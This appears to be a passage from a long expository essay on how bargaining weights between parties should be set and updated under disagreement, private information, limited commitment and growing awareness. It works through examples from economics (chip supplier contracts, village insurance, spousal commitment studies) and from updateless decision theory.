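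Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, trace the problem to the conflict between ex ante and ex post standards. An ex ante standard is based on people's preferences before the uncertainty resolves, whatever probabilities they used. An ex post standard is based on their preferences in each state, with society judging the odds for itself. The two generally conflict unless people assign the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato therefore separate the uncertainty people agree about from the uncertainty they don't. For Ann and Ben, we can imagine a second coin, alongside the disputed one, that both consider fair.

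Mongin and Pivato derive two compromises. The first keeps the ex ante standard in full. Society forms no probabilities for the disputed coin, and how it weighs people's interests can depend on how that coin lands. This compromise has the same form as Critch's shifting weight, and under it society still approves of the bet. The second requires society to follow unanimous preferences only about prospects where the disputed coin is already settled. Society then uses its own probabilities for that coin, which need not be related to Ann's or Ben's. It would respect a deal they both wanted on the fair coin, but it could refuse to let them bet on the disputed one. Mongin and Pivato favour the second compromise because it avoids the objection from spurious unanimity.

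I think the objection has more force against an arbitrator than against Ann and Ben. An arbitrator who approves the cake bet knows that at least one of the two is wrong and that the bet destroys value. Ann is bargaining only for herself. If she has heard Ben's reasons and still believes heads has a probability of 0.8, betting is her best option by her own estimate. Ben's eagerness to bet should have made her check her reasons, but Critch's theorem assumes that both of them have already done so.

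The objection also doesn't apply to the original agreement about the large and small prizes. Giving the larger prize to its owner is better for both people than waiting and then holding even lotteries, at any shared probability of heads between 1/11 and 10/11. Ann would still want the agreement if she adopted Ben's odds, since she would expect 2 from it but only 1.4 from waiting. By contrast, the bet on the prize of 10 would be worth only 2 to her at Ben's odds, compared with 5 from an even split.

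### One set of beliefs for the pair

Dietrich asks instead how a group can behave like one rational agent, with a single set of probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule. He proposes combining utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a geometric mean. For Ann and Ben, the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2 is √0.16 = 0.4 for both heads and tails. Scaled to add to 1, each probability becomes one half. As a pair, they treat the coin as fair, keep μ at 1, and have no reason to bet. Alice and Bob would halve their cake.

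The ordinary average of 0.8 and 0.2 is also one half, so a single coin doesn't show why the mean should be geometric. Dietrich's theorem excludes cases with exactly two states, where his axioms also allow ordinary averages. He illustrates the difference between the two kinds of average with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Either the first is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a superior weapon and would win with it.

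| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has the better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean, scaled to add to 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The first gentleman values winning at 1 and losing at −5. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. Each expects to win, so both want the duel. The group averages their utilities, which makes a win for the first worth 0.5 and a win for the second worth −2. Under either set of averaged probabilities, the duel is worth about −0.75 to the group, so the group refuses a duel that both members want.

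Now they learn that the second gentleman has no special weapon. By Bayes' rule, a group that used the ordinary average should give the first gentleman a chance of 0.50/0.60, or 0.83, and approve the duel. But if the two gentlemen update separately and then average, they get 0.72, and the group still refuses. The group therefore can't carry out an earlier plan to fight on learning that there is no weapon.

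Geometric means avoid this. News that rules out one state doesn't change the ratio of the probabilities each gentleman gives the other two, which stays at 17 to 1 for the first gentleman and 1 to 1 for the second. The group's ratio is the geometric mean of these, about 4.1 to 1, both before and after the news. Whether the group averages first or updates first, it gives the first gentleman a chance of 0.80 and narrowly approves of the duel.

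This is related to Critch's theorem. The ordinary average would also have given 0.83 after the news if the group had then counted the first gentleman's beliefs three times as heavily as the second's, which is the ratio of the probabilities they had given the news (0.9 and 0.3). But the group would have to remember those earlier predictions. Dietrich points out that ordinary averaging can't follow Bayes' rule if the weights depend only on the members' current attitudes, unless one member dictates the group's beliefs.

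Critch's parties always get a policy that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs, but they have to let the weight on their utilities move. Dietrich's group keeps that weight fixed and has consistent beliefs, but it may overrule its members, since he requires it to respect unanimity only when everyone's probabilities are the same. I think Ann and Ben would prefer Critch's policy if they were free to choose, since each expects more from it. Dietrich's rule suits them better if they want to act as a lasting partnership, or if an arbitrator decides for them.

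### When Ann has already looked

Critch assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. If Ben favours tails because he has seen some evidence, Ann should want to know what it is, and Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for it. But people often know something before they start to bargain and would rather not reveal it. They can no longer make the deal they would have made when neither knew anything.

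Suppose a fair coin has already landed and Ann has looked at it. Ben knows she has looked but not what she saw, and both will see the coin when they divide the prizes. If Ben proposes a μ of 1, Ann accepts if she saw heads, because she gets 10 instead of the 5 she would get from a later even lottery. If she saw tails, she refuses, because she would get nothing from the agreement and 0.5 from the lottery. She therefore accepts only when the agreement is bad for Ben, so he shouldn't propose it.

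No other deal can help both Ben and Ann regardless of whether she saw heads or tails. Ben will give something up after heads only if he gets something after tails, and if Ann has already seen tails, she has no reason to give it to him.

Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, extended Nash's rule to problems like this. A party's type is what it privately knows. Harsanyi and Selten in effect treat each type that a party might have as a separate bargainer, much as Garrabrant divided his video-game player into one party for each world. Their solution maximises a product that includes every type's expected utility, raised to the power of that type's probability. For the coin, this is

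√(Ann's utility if she saw heads) × √(Ann's utility if she saw tails) × (Ben's expected utility)

If failing to agree is worth 0, the product is largest when Ann gets her prize for certain after heads and has a one-in-three chance of it after tails. Ben then expects 3.33, whereas each would have expected 5 if they had applied Nash's rule before anyone looked. Ben expects less because the product is zero unless the Ann who saw tails gets something. Giving her a share raises Ann's average over both types by only 0.17 and lowers Ben's expectation by 1.67. The Ann who saw tails will still refuse this deal if she can insist on waiting, since waiting gives her 0.5 and the deal gives her 0.33.

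*Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, 2010) shows that there is exactly one way to rescale the types' utilities so that equalising them and maximising their average, as judged before anyone knows their type, lead to the same choice. That choice maximises the product in Myerson's version of Harsanyi and Selten's solution. Garrabrant found the same relation between scales and Nash's rule.

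Treutlein's distant agents also hold private information, since each already knows its own values and circumstances before it considers cooperating. Their gains from trade depend on how likely each type thinks the other types are, given its own type. A type that is sure everyone else shares its type has nobody to trade with. In a two-type model of Treutlein's where utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of the probability that each type gives to the other. Halving that probability cuts the gains to about a quarter. With logarithmic utilities, the gains fall more slowly as the probability falls.

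### The chip supplier's avoidable risk

*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) gives an example of what parties who know different things lose by bargaining separately in each state. A laptop manufacturer and a microchip supplier must agree on how to divide their profits. Only the supplier knows whether it will have an old or a new chip ready, and only the manufacturer knows whether its other components will be old or new. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new parts. Everyone can see all the parts when production starts, so a contract can make the payments depend on them.

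The manufacturer cares only about its average profit. The supplier is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its payment. If they apply Nash's rule in each state, the problem has the same form as the tariff problem, and the supplier gets a third of the profit. The table compares this with two other contracts, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Old components, old chip | Old components, new chip | New components, old chip | New components, new chip |
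|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 12 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Supplier's payment, Nash in each state | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Supplier's payment, Myerson's solution | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Supplier's payment, Harsanyi and Selten's solution | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under Nash's rule, a supplier with an old chip gets 4 or 3, depending on the manufacturer's components, which it knows nothing about. A supplier with a new chip gets 4 or 5. The manufacturer doesn't mind risk and could bear it for the supplier. Myerson's 1984 solution does this by paying 3.5 for an old chip and 4.5 for a new one, whatever the components. The supplier gets the same average payment as before, without the risk, and the manufacturer's average profit is still 8, whether its components are old or new. De Clippel and his coauthors report that, when frontiers are smooth, a contract that applies Nash's rule in each state can nearly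 always be improved in a similar way.

We can measure the gain by asking what certain payment the supplier would value as much as each contract.

| Contract | Worth to a supplier with an old chip | Worth to a supplier with a new chip | Worth before the supplier knows its chip | Weight μ on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash in each state | 3.482 | 4.486 | 3.968 | 3.46, 4 or 4.47 |
| Myerson | 3.500 | 4.500 | 3.984 | 3.74 or 4.24 |
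| Harsanyi and Selten | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4 |

The last column shows whether the supplier's weight is constant under each solution. Under Nash's rule, the weight depends on both firms' parts. Under Myerson's solution, it depends on the supplier's chip but not on the components. Under Harsanyi and Selten's, it is 4 in every state.

The payments under Nash's rule are efficient ex post but not at the interim stage, when each firm knows only its own parts, because Myerson's contract is better for both types of supplier and no worse for either type of manufacturer. Myerson's contract is interim efficient but not ex ante efficient, because before the supplier knew its chip, it would have preferred a flat payment of 4, and the manufacturer would have been indifferent. Once the supplier knows its chip, the flat payment would make a supplier with a new chip worse off.

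De Clippel and his coauthors also ask which contract the firms would reach if they start bargaining when each already knows its own parts. In their model, each firm proposes a contract and then chooses whether to insist on it or be willing to accept the other's. If neither insists, they pick one of the two proposals at random. If one insists, they probably adopt its proposal, but the talks may fail. If both insist, the talks fail. The researchers study equilibria in which neither firm insists, and let the chance of failure when only one insists shrink towards zero. In this example, Myerson's agreement is the only interim-efficient one that the firms can approach in this way. We should therefore not expect firms that already know their parts to agree on the flat payment, even though it is a good deal for firms that sign early.

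### Agreements that survive private information

Even if the firms sign a contract early, they might later agree to replace it. Holmstrom and Myerson call a decision rule durable if the parties, each knowing their own type, would never vote unanimously to replace it. The payments under Nash's rule aren't durable. If someone proposed paying the supplier 3.49 for an old chip and 4.49 for a new one, both types of supplier would gain slightly, and the manufacturer would save $10,000 on average whatever its components.

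The flat payment of 4 is durable, although a supplier with a new chip would like to change it. If such a supplier asked for the Nash payments, the manufacturer could infer that the chip was new. A manufacturer with new components would then refuse because it would expect to pay 5 instead of 4, while one with old components would pay 4 either way. De Clippel and colleagues note that the durable contracts are exactly the interim-efficient ones when everyone can verify the parties' types by the time they carry out the contract.

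If nobody can verify the types, the parties have to rely on what they tell each other, and a deal works only if nobody can gain by lying. Economists call such a deal incentive-compatible. Under Myerson's contract, a supplier with an old chip would claim to have a new one, because it would then receive 4.5 instead of 3.5. The flat payment gives neither firm a reason to lie, since neither has to report anything.

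The need for truthful reports also limits what Ann and Ben can do with a fixed weight. Suppose Ben's prize after heads is equally likely to be worth 12 or 1 to him, and only he knows which. With μ at 1, Ben should get his prize if it is worth 12, and Ann should get hers otherwise. But if Ann just asks him before the flip, he will say 12 either way.

They can remove Ben's reason to lie by agreeing that if he says 12, he gets his prize after heads, but Ann has a one in ten chance of getting hers after tails. A false claim then gains him 1 after heads and loses him 1 on average after tails, while a true claim gains him 12 and loses him the same 1. The rule is wasteful because it sometimes gives Ann a prize worth 1 to her when Ben could have had one worth 10 to him. The expected weighted sum is 10.275 under this rule, compared with 10.5 if they could see what the prize was worth, and 10 if they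 ignored Ben's information and always gave Ann her prize after heads.

Holmstrom and Myerson have six concepts of efficiency because, at each of the three stages, we can compare an agreement with every conceivable alternative or only with alternatives under which people would report truthfully. Their paper includes an agreement that is efficient among the incentive-compatible ones but that the parties may still unanimously reject. This can happen because efficiency takes into account every type the parties might have had, but the parties vote according to the types they actually have, so they may all gain from a change that would hurt a type nobody turned out to have. Holmstrom and Myerson show, however, that some durable rules, which the parties would not unanimously reject, always exist.

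These complications are a reason to reach agreement before anyone learns anything private, if possible. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford 1985) studies how private information interacts with the time at which parties commit themselves. De Clippel's work on egalitarianism shows that timing can determine whether a rule can always produce efficient agreements and ensure that nobody loses when more options become available. No rule can always do both when people have private information, even if they can compensate each other with money. With such compensation, a rule can do both if people choose before they learn anything private.

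### News that comes too early

Public information can cause similar harm. Suppose the two firms are about to sign the contract with a flat payment of 4, and neither yet knows anything about its parts. A trade magazine then reveals which chip the supplier will have. The manufacturer won't pay 4 for a chip that everyone knows is old, and the supplier won't accept 4 for one that everyone knows is new. If they sign Myerson's contract instead, the supplier's prospects before the magazine came out were worth 3.984 to it, not 4. If the magazine also reveals the components and the firms apply Nash's rule to what they know, the figure is 3.968. The manufacturer's average profit is 8 in every case, so the news makes the supplier worse off without benefiting the manufacturer.

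People can insure each other only against what they don't yet know. Jack Hirshleifer made this point in 1971, and economists now call it the Hirshleifer effect. Nobody will sell ordinary fire insurance for a house that everyone knows is going to burn down, and the owner of a house that everyone knows is safe won't buy any. The chip supplier loses little from early news because its payments don't vary much. If the news left it with either 8 or nothing, with equal probability, its prospects would be worth only 2 to it, half as much as a certain payment of 4.

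Ann and Ben suffer a loss of the same kind when they see the coin before they bargain.

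## What happens to the weight when nobody can enforce the agreement?

Agreeing before the flip protects Ann and Ben only if they both keep the agreement afterwards. So far they have relied on a contract, or on the belief that keeping an agreement is rational. Suppose now that they have neither, and that each will leave whenever leaving is better for them. Economists handle this case with participation constraints, which require that, after a given outcome, a party does at least as well by staying as by leaving. An agreement that meets this condition for both parties after every outcome is self-enforcing.

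On the curved frontiers, a μ of 1 gives the winner of the flip 9.95 and the loser 0.10. Suppose the loser can leave with 0.3, in which case the winner gets nothing. After heads, Ben would leave to gain 0.2, and Ann would lose everything. They can foresee this, so they should plan to give the loser at least 0.3. They shouldn't plan to give more, because each is equally likely to win or lose, and raising the loser's payoff slightly above 0.3 reduces the winner's payoff by about 3.1 times as much. The best self-enforcing agreement therefore gives the loser 0.3 and the winner 10√(1 − 0.3²), or 9.54. Each expects 4.92, only 2% less than with an enforceable contract.

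Ben's weight after heads rises from 1 to about 3.1. A fresh Nash bargain with no deal at 0 would have raised it to 10. How far the weight has to move depends on what the loser could get by refusing:

| The loser can refuse and get | The loser gets | The winner gets | Each expects | Loser's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 0.10 | 9.95 | 5.02 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.54 | 4.92 | 3.1 |
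| 0.50 | 0.50 | 8.66 | 4.58 | 5.8 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.07 | 3.89 | 10 |

The bottom row covers the case where Ben can force Ann into a new Nash bargain, not just leave. Refusing to keep the agreement is then worth 0.71 to him, and agreeing early achieves nothing that waiting wouldn't. The usefulness of an early agreement therefore depends heavily on whether the alternative to keeping it is parting or bargaining again.

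### How future dealings protect the agreement

People who will meet again have more to lose. Suppose Ann and Ben may face the same coin repeatedly, and that a loser who refuses to honour the agreement does get a fresh bargain. But from then on, they also bargain afresh after every later flip. With μ at 1, a loser who refuses gains 0.61 now and gives up an expected 1.14 on each later flip. If the chance of another flip is always δ, they can expect δ/(1 − δ) more flips, so the loser will keep the agreement when

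1.14 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.61

which holds when δ is at least about 0.35. For smaller chances, we can work out the best agreement that a loser would still keep.

| Chance of another flip | The loser gets | Each expects per flip | Loser's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% or more | 0.10 | 5.02 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 4.97 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 4.74 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 4.20 | 8.1 |
| 18% or less | 0.71 | 3.89 | 10 |

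A discount factor, which measures how much people value next period's utility relative to this period's, plays the same role as the chance of another flip. In *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, Kocherlakota (1996) showed that when people insure each other against bad luck without enforcement, efficient arrangements share risk fully in the long run if the people are patient enough, but never share it fully if they are less patient. An earlier draft, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, concludes that the lack of commitment is irrelevant in the long run when some fully efficient arrangement is self-enforcing.

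### The rule for moving the weight

In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) consider two households that share their incomes without legal enforcement, and work out whether the weight should go back once it has moved. A household that breaks the arrangement loses all future insurance and may also face a direct penalty, such as a summons before the village council.

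In one of their examples, each household has an independent one-in-ten chance every year of losing half its income, and utility is the logarithm of consumption. Let a normal income be 100 and the discount factor 0.95. If only the first household has a bad year, full insurance would give each of them 75. But the second household would rather end the arrangement than give away 25. It will give at most 23.5, and only because it gets something back later. The two then divide their joint income 51 to 49 in favour of the second household, so μ is 51/49, or about 1.04.

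The households keep that weight in the following years. When both incomes are normal, the second household gets 102 and the first gets 98, much as if the first were repaying a loan. If both have a bad year, the repayment falls from 2 to 1. The repayments stop only when the second household has a bad year alone. The first household then needs a reason to help, so the split reverses to 51 to 49 in its favour.

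If the households instead returned to an even split in every normal year, the lucky household would have less reason to help, and the most it would give would fall to about 16. So they insure each other better by keeping the weight at its new value.

Ligon and his coauthors prove that every efficient self-enforcing arrangement in their model sets the weight by the following rule. Each state s has a range of weights at which both parties will stay. At the bottom of the range, Lₛ, the second party is just willing to stay, and at the top, Hₛ, the first party is. When state s occurs, the parties keep the weight they used last time if it lies within the range. If it is below Lₛ, they raise it to Lₛ, and if it is above Hₛ, they lower it to Hₛ. They apply the rule again in the next period, starting from the resulting weight.

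In the farming example, μ must be at least 1.04 when only the first household has a bad year and at most 0.96 when only the second does, so no constant weight can last. If the discount factor is above 0.965, the ranges for all states overlap, and the households can choose a weight in the overlap and never change it. If they start outside the overlap, the rule eventually moves the weight into it, where it stays constant. If the discount factor is below 0.855, the households can't sustain any insurance.

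Under this rule, whenever a party is about to leave, the new weight depends only on the current state, so earlier help no longer affects it. But past help can also outweigh present need. Ligon and his coauthors describe a case with three income levels where a low-income household pays a middle-income one because it received help the year before. In a larger group, if one member has to be persuaded to stay, all the members who are not about to leave give up the same fraction of their consumption, so their weights relative to one another don't change.

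The rule moves the weight towards whoever might leave, rather than compensating people for bad luck. In the coin example the loser might leave, but in the farming example it is the lucky household, because it has to give something up.

### Why earlier promises change later choices

When Alice packed her raingear, she could work out the best action for each forecast separately. Participation constraints prevent this, because the households' plans for next year affect whether they will cooperate this year. Marcet and Marimon (2019) study such problems in general in *Recursive Contracts*. Solutions to these problems don't satisfy the Bellman equation, the usual tool for planning over many periods, which finds the best choice at each date given the situation at that date. If the two households chose what was best in a normal year at their original weight of 1, they would divide their income evenly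 and break the promise that had persuaded the second household to help.

Marcet and Marimon restore the step-by-step method by adding a variable that carries information from the past. For Ann and Ben, this variable is the weight. Each participation constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much the weighted sum would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero if the party would stay anyway. Otherwise the parties add it to that party's weight, which then applies to the party's utility both now and later. In the single flip with an exit worth 0.3, Ben's multiplier after heads is about 2.1, which raises his weight from 1 to 3.1. At the new weight, giving him 0.3 is the best choice, so the parties are again maximising a weighted sum.

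Cole and Kubler, in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, point out that this method fails without further changes if the frontier has straight stretches. In the straight-line coin example, Ann and Ben can give Ben 0.3 after heads only by using a lottery that he wins 30% of the time. But every lottery after heads goes with the same μ of 10, so they can no longer tell from the weight what Ben was promised. Ann also gives up more, since her expected utility after heads falls to 7, and each of them expects only 3.65 before the flip.

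An agreement that lets the weight change is less efficient ex ante than one that keeps it constant, but it is still a single policy chosen before the coin flip. When Ann raises Ben's weight to 3.1, she is following that policy.

### Evidence from three villages

Ligon and his coauthors tested their model on six years of data from 106 households in three villages in southern India. With full insurance, a household's consumption should depend on the village's total and not on its own luck. But when a household's share of village income rose, its share of consumption rose by about 28% as much in Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara, so households shared most, but not all, of their risk.

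The researchers compared four models by how well they fitted each household's consumption. In the table, numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Model | What happens to the weights | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Each household consumes its own income | −207.0 | −197.7 | −153.5 |
| Full insurance | They stay fixed | −95.0 | −76.4 | −30.6 |
| Limited commitment without memory | They move when necessary, then go back | −65.1 | −70.2 | −13.2 |
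| Limited commitment with memory | They move when necessary, then stay | −64.1 | −63.2 | −6.3 |

Fixed weights fit the data much better than no insurance, and weights that can move fit better still. The evidence that weights stay at their new values is weaker. In Aurepalle, the two versions of limited commitment fit almost equally well, and the version with memory has an extra parameter to adjust. Ligon and his coauthors also do not treat the differences in fit as formal statistical tests, partly because the sample is small.

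No single set of parameters explained all the data. When the researchers fitted the model to the level of each household's consumption, it predicted almost no response to changes in income. When they fitted it to changes in consumption, it predicted a response of about 12.5% in Aurepalle and Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara, which is about right except in Aurepalle. But this second version predicted more inequality than the villages had, and wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. Its estimate of the penalty for breaking an arrangement was also near zero, while the first version's was between 12% and 21% of a household's consumption every year. So the data don't show whether villagers kept their agreements mainly for the sake of future help or because of something like shame.

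### Do spouses keep the weight they started with?

Married couples are a closer match for Ann and Ben because two people make long-term plans and neither can legally give up the right to leave. Economists who study households call each spouse's weight in the joint decision a Pareto weight, and they distinguish three possibilities.

| | Full commitment | Limited commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
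| What moves the weight after the wedding | Nothing | News that would make a spouse leave | All current news |
| Does last year's news affect this year's weight? | No | Yes | No |
| Effect on the weight of a cash payment to the wife | None | Lasting, if it forces a change | Temporary |

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, devised the first formal test of full commitment, under which the weights stay constant. If they do, current news should not change how a couple divides what it has, except by making both richer or poorer. Mazzocco rejected full commitment using American consumption data. Other researchers often took this as evidence for limited commitment, but the test can't distinguish limited commitment from no commitment, because current news can move the weight under both.

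Lise and Yamada (2014), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, used records of what each spouse in Japanese couples spent and how they used their time. Across couples, the wife's weight was strongly related to her relative earning power. Within a couple, unexpected changes in relative wages also moved the weight, but only about half as strongly, and the effect was statistically significant only for large changes. Lise and Yamada concluded that spouses insure each other fully against small shocks and renegotiate after large ones. This is what the rule for moving the weight predicts, although the effects of small shocks would also be harder to detect.

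Past wage surprises can help distinguish limited commitment from no commitment. A surprise from an earlier year should still affect today's weight if the weight stays where it has moved, but not if spouses bargain afresh every year. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2022), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, tested this on about two decades of data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. They found that favourable surprises, both current and past, reduced a person's own working hours and increased their partner's. They rejected both full commitment and no commitment. But couples differed greatly. Many behaved as though their weights were fixed, while in others the weights clearly responded to news.

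Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues (2026) then extended their test to Europe in *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply*, using surveys of 39,804 two-earner couples in 15 countries between 2005 and 2019. They predicted each person's wage growth from characteristics such as age and education, and treated any difference between actual and predicted growth as a surprise. They then estimated how these surprises affected both partners' working hours, after allowing for income, wealth, taxes and other influences.

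Someone whose weight rises should get more leisure, while their partner works more. Researchers can't test this with a person's own current wage, because a higher wage also makes each hour of work more rewarding. They can use the person's wage surprise from last year or the partner's wage surprises. Earlier researchers tested only whether such effects existed. Chiappori and his coauthors also checked whether the effects had the predicted sign, so the data could count against limited commitment as well as for it.

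They rejected the full-commitment model in 11 of the 15 countries, though only at the 10% level in Hungary and Spain. In the same 11 countries, the older test rejected the no-commitment model. Their stricter test, which adds a condition on signs, did not reject the no-commitment model at the 10% level in Hungary or the Czech Republic. In Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, they could reject neither full commitment nor no commitment. They didn't reject limited commitment in any country at the 5% level. The lowest p-value was 0.087, in Greece.

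The test of limited commitment is easier to pass than these results may suggest. It requires effects in a certain direction, so estimates near zero are hardly evidence against limited commitment. A couple whose bargaining weight never moves because neither partner has come close to leaving would also pass. We therefore learn little from the four countries where the researchers couldn't reject anything.

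The clearest result also has more than one possible explanation. In all 11 countries where the researchers rejected full commitment, men, women or both worked significantly less if their wages had been higher than expected the year before. A higher bargaining weight would explain this, but so would a couple feeling richer and taking more time off. The researchers control for income and wealth, but they had to estimate wealth from interest, dividends and profits. A shift in the weight should also make the partner work more, which would help separate the two explanations. But the estimates of the partner's response were mostly too imprecise to tell, and in France one had the wrong sign.

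Differences in patience between spouses can also look like renegotiation. If one spouse cares more about the future, a fixed agreement will favour that spouse more and more as the years pass. *Consume now or later?* found that allowing for limited differences in patience within couples could account for the choices of 98.4% of households in a short panel. Such differences don't explain why a wage surprise should matter, but they are a reason not to infer renegotiation merely from a gradual change in what a couple buys.

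Where the weights did move in Europe, the changes were usually small. In most countries, a 10% surprise in a person's wage changed their weight a year later by no more than about 1%, though in Italy and Luxembourg the change was as large as 3%. On the curved frontiers, Ann and Ben lost very little even when the weight changed much more than that. A couple's frontiers may have a different shape, and small changes can add up over a marriage, but these estimates don't suggest that couples lose much by adjusting the weight.

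### Planning for the possibility of leaving

When nobody can enforce the agreement, the weight may have to change after the coin flip. If Ann insists on keeping Ben's weight, μ, at 1 after heads, he leaves and she gets nothing. If she raises it to 3.1, she gets 9.54. She should therefore want the concession as much as he does, and both should want to agree on its size beforehand. Otherwise Ben may claim that he could leave with 0.6 when he could really leave with 0.3, or use the need for some change to renegotiate everything.

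They could also make leaving less attractive, for instance by putting up a deposit or arranging to depend on each other in future. In the coin example this brings the weight closer to 1 and benefits both of them before the flip. The effects are more mixed in a marriage. Theloudis and his coauthors note that commitment helps couples invest together and share risks, but that its limits let people leave a bad marriage and protect them from economic abuse by their partner. Unlike Ann and Ben, a couple can't know everything that might happen to them, and one of them may become someone the other would never have agreed to live with.

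The household studies provide some evidence that people can keep a weight through ordinary changes of fortune without a court to enforce it. They don't show how many people would keep it if leaving were clearly better for them. A husband's weight may stay constant for twenty years because he honors the agreement, or because he never had a better alternative.

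## How far back should the agreement reach, and when is it better to wait?

Ann and Ben do better if they agree before the coin lands. By the same reasoning, they might do better still by agreeing earlier. Suppose a machine first picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 95% of the time and one that lands tails 95% of the time. Ann and Ben both see which coin the machine picked before the toss.

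| When they agree | Each expects at the start |
|---|---|
| Before the machine picks a coin | 5.00 |
| After the pick but before the toss | 3.43 |
| After the toss | 2.75 |

Before the pick, their positions are symmetric, so they can agree on a μ of 1. After the pick, one of them is the clear favourite, and the other would rather wait than accept a μ of 1. If they then apply Nash's rule with waiting as the disagreement point, as in the middle row, the favourite gets 6.01 and the other gets 0.85.

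The parties could go back further, to a time before they knew what the prizes were or what they would want. But the further back they go, the less they know, and the more their choice of weight depends on guesses they may later think were poor. The coin example avoids this problem only because its description includes the odds.

### Which beliefs should count?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the same problem, because an agent using it follows the policy that is best by its prior. In the counterfactual mugging, we take the prior to be 50-50 because Nesov's story includes a fair coin. A real agent would have to learn that Omega exists and tosses fair coins, and before then it would have had to take many stranger possibilities seriously.

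In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Abram Demski, who studies decision theory, describes an agent that starts out thinking it is equally likely to end up on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, an agent following UDT will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even after it is obvious that the agent is not in Lizard World. If Ben reasoned like this, he might break his agreement for the sake of a world he ruled out years ago.

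In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin flip. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. The costs and benefits grow in proportion, so an agent that should pay once should pay forever. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth, after giving away $10,000 for a world that never existed.

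Demski considers requiring an agent to update on every fact eventually, perhaps long after observing it. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. One objection is that stopping is a mistake according to the agent's prior, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself in advance to keep paying. Demski replies that the agent's reasons are only as good as its prior. People don't know exactly what their own prior is, or which one they would endorse on reflection. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI could find out which was right, they would want the AI to use that one instead of acting forever on an even mixture of the two.

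### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A prior can also omit a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it, as when a player discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They study a game of Chicken between a driver and a predictor who moves first. The driver gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if the predictor drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

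A normal predictor foresees the driver's policy and does whatever is best for itself. If she would drive on no matter what, it swerves. She therefore plans to drive on no matter what, and expects a payoff of 0. But she hasn't considered that she might meet a "crazy" predictor, which always drives on. This possibility occurs to her only when the predictor drives on.

A closed-minded updateless driver keeps to her plan and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability, c, she should have given to crazy predictors at the start if she had thought of them. Under that prior, the expected value of always driving on was −10c, and the expected value of swerving whenever the predictor drives on was −1, so she swerves if c is more than one tenth. If c is smaller, she still drives on. A driver who updated would swerve whatever the value of c, because the predictor has already moved.

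An open-minded driver can be manipulated. A normal predictor may drive on just to make her think of crazy predictors, and if she then swerves, she gets −1 where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always do what is best by its revised prior and also be immune to this kind of manipulation, and they prefer doing what is best by the revised prior. If c is 0.2, she loses 2 on average by refusing ever to swerve and 1 by swerving, so she does better to swerve, even though this lets normal predictors take advantage of her.

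Suppose Ann and Ben's coin lands heads, and they then discover that it has two heads, which neither had considered. Ben may say that he never had a chance and the agreement is void. If they are open-minded in this sense, they should ask how likely a two-headed coin was, given what they knew before the flip. If a two-tailed coin was equally likely, their positions were symmetric, and μ should stay at 1. But if the coin came from a joke shop where nine coins in ten have two heads and the rest are fair, the probability of heads was 95%. Ben would have refused a μ of 1 at those odds, so they should use the terms they would have agreed on instead.

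Ann and Ben may find it hard to agree on what the earlier probability should have been. Suppose someone divides political views into liberal, centrist and conservative, as in an example in Pettigrew (2022), *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* This person thinks a friend has a 50% chance of being liberal, 30% of being centrist and 20% of being conservative, and then hears of a fourth kind of view. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities should stay in the ratio of 5 to 3 to 2, but the rule doesn't specify how much probability to give the new one. Critics reject even the fixed ratio, because discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence. So Ann and Ben could both be reasonable and still disagree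 about what they should have agreed to.

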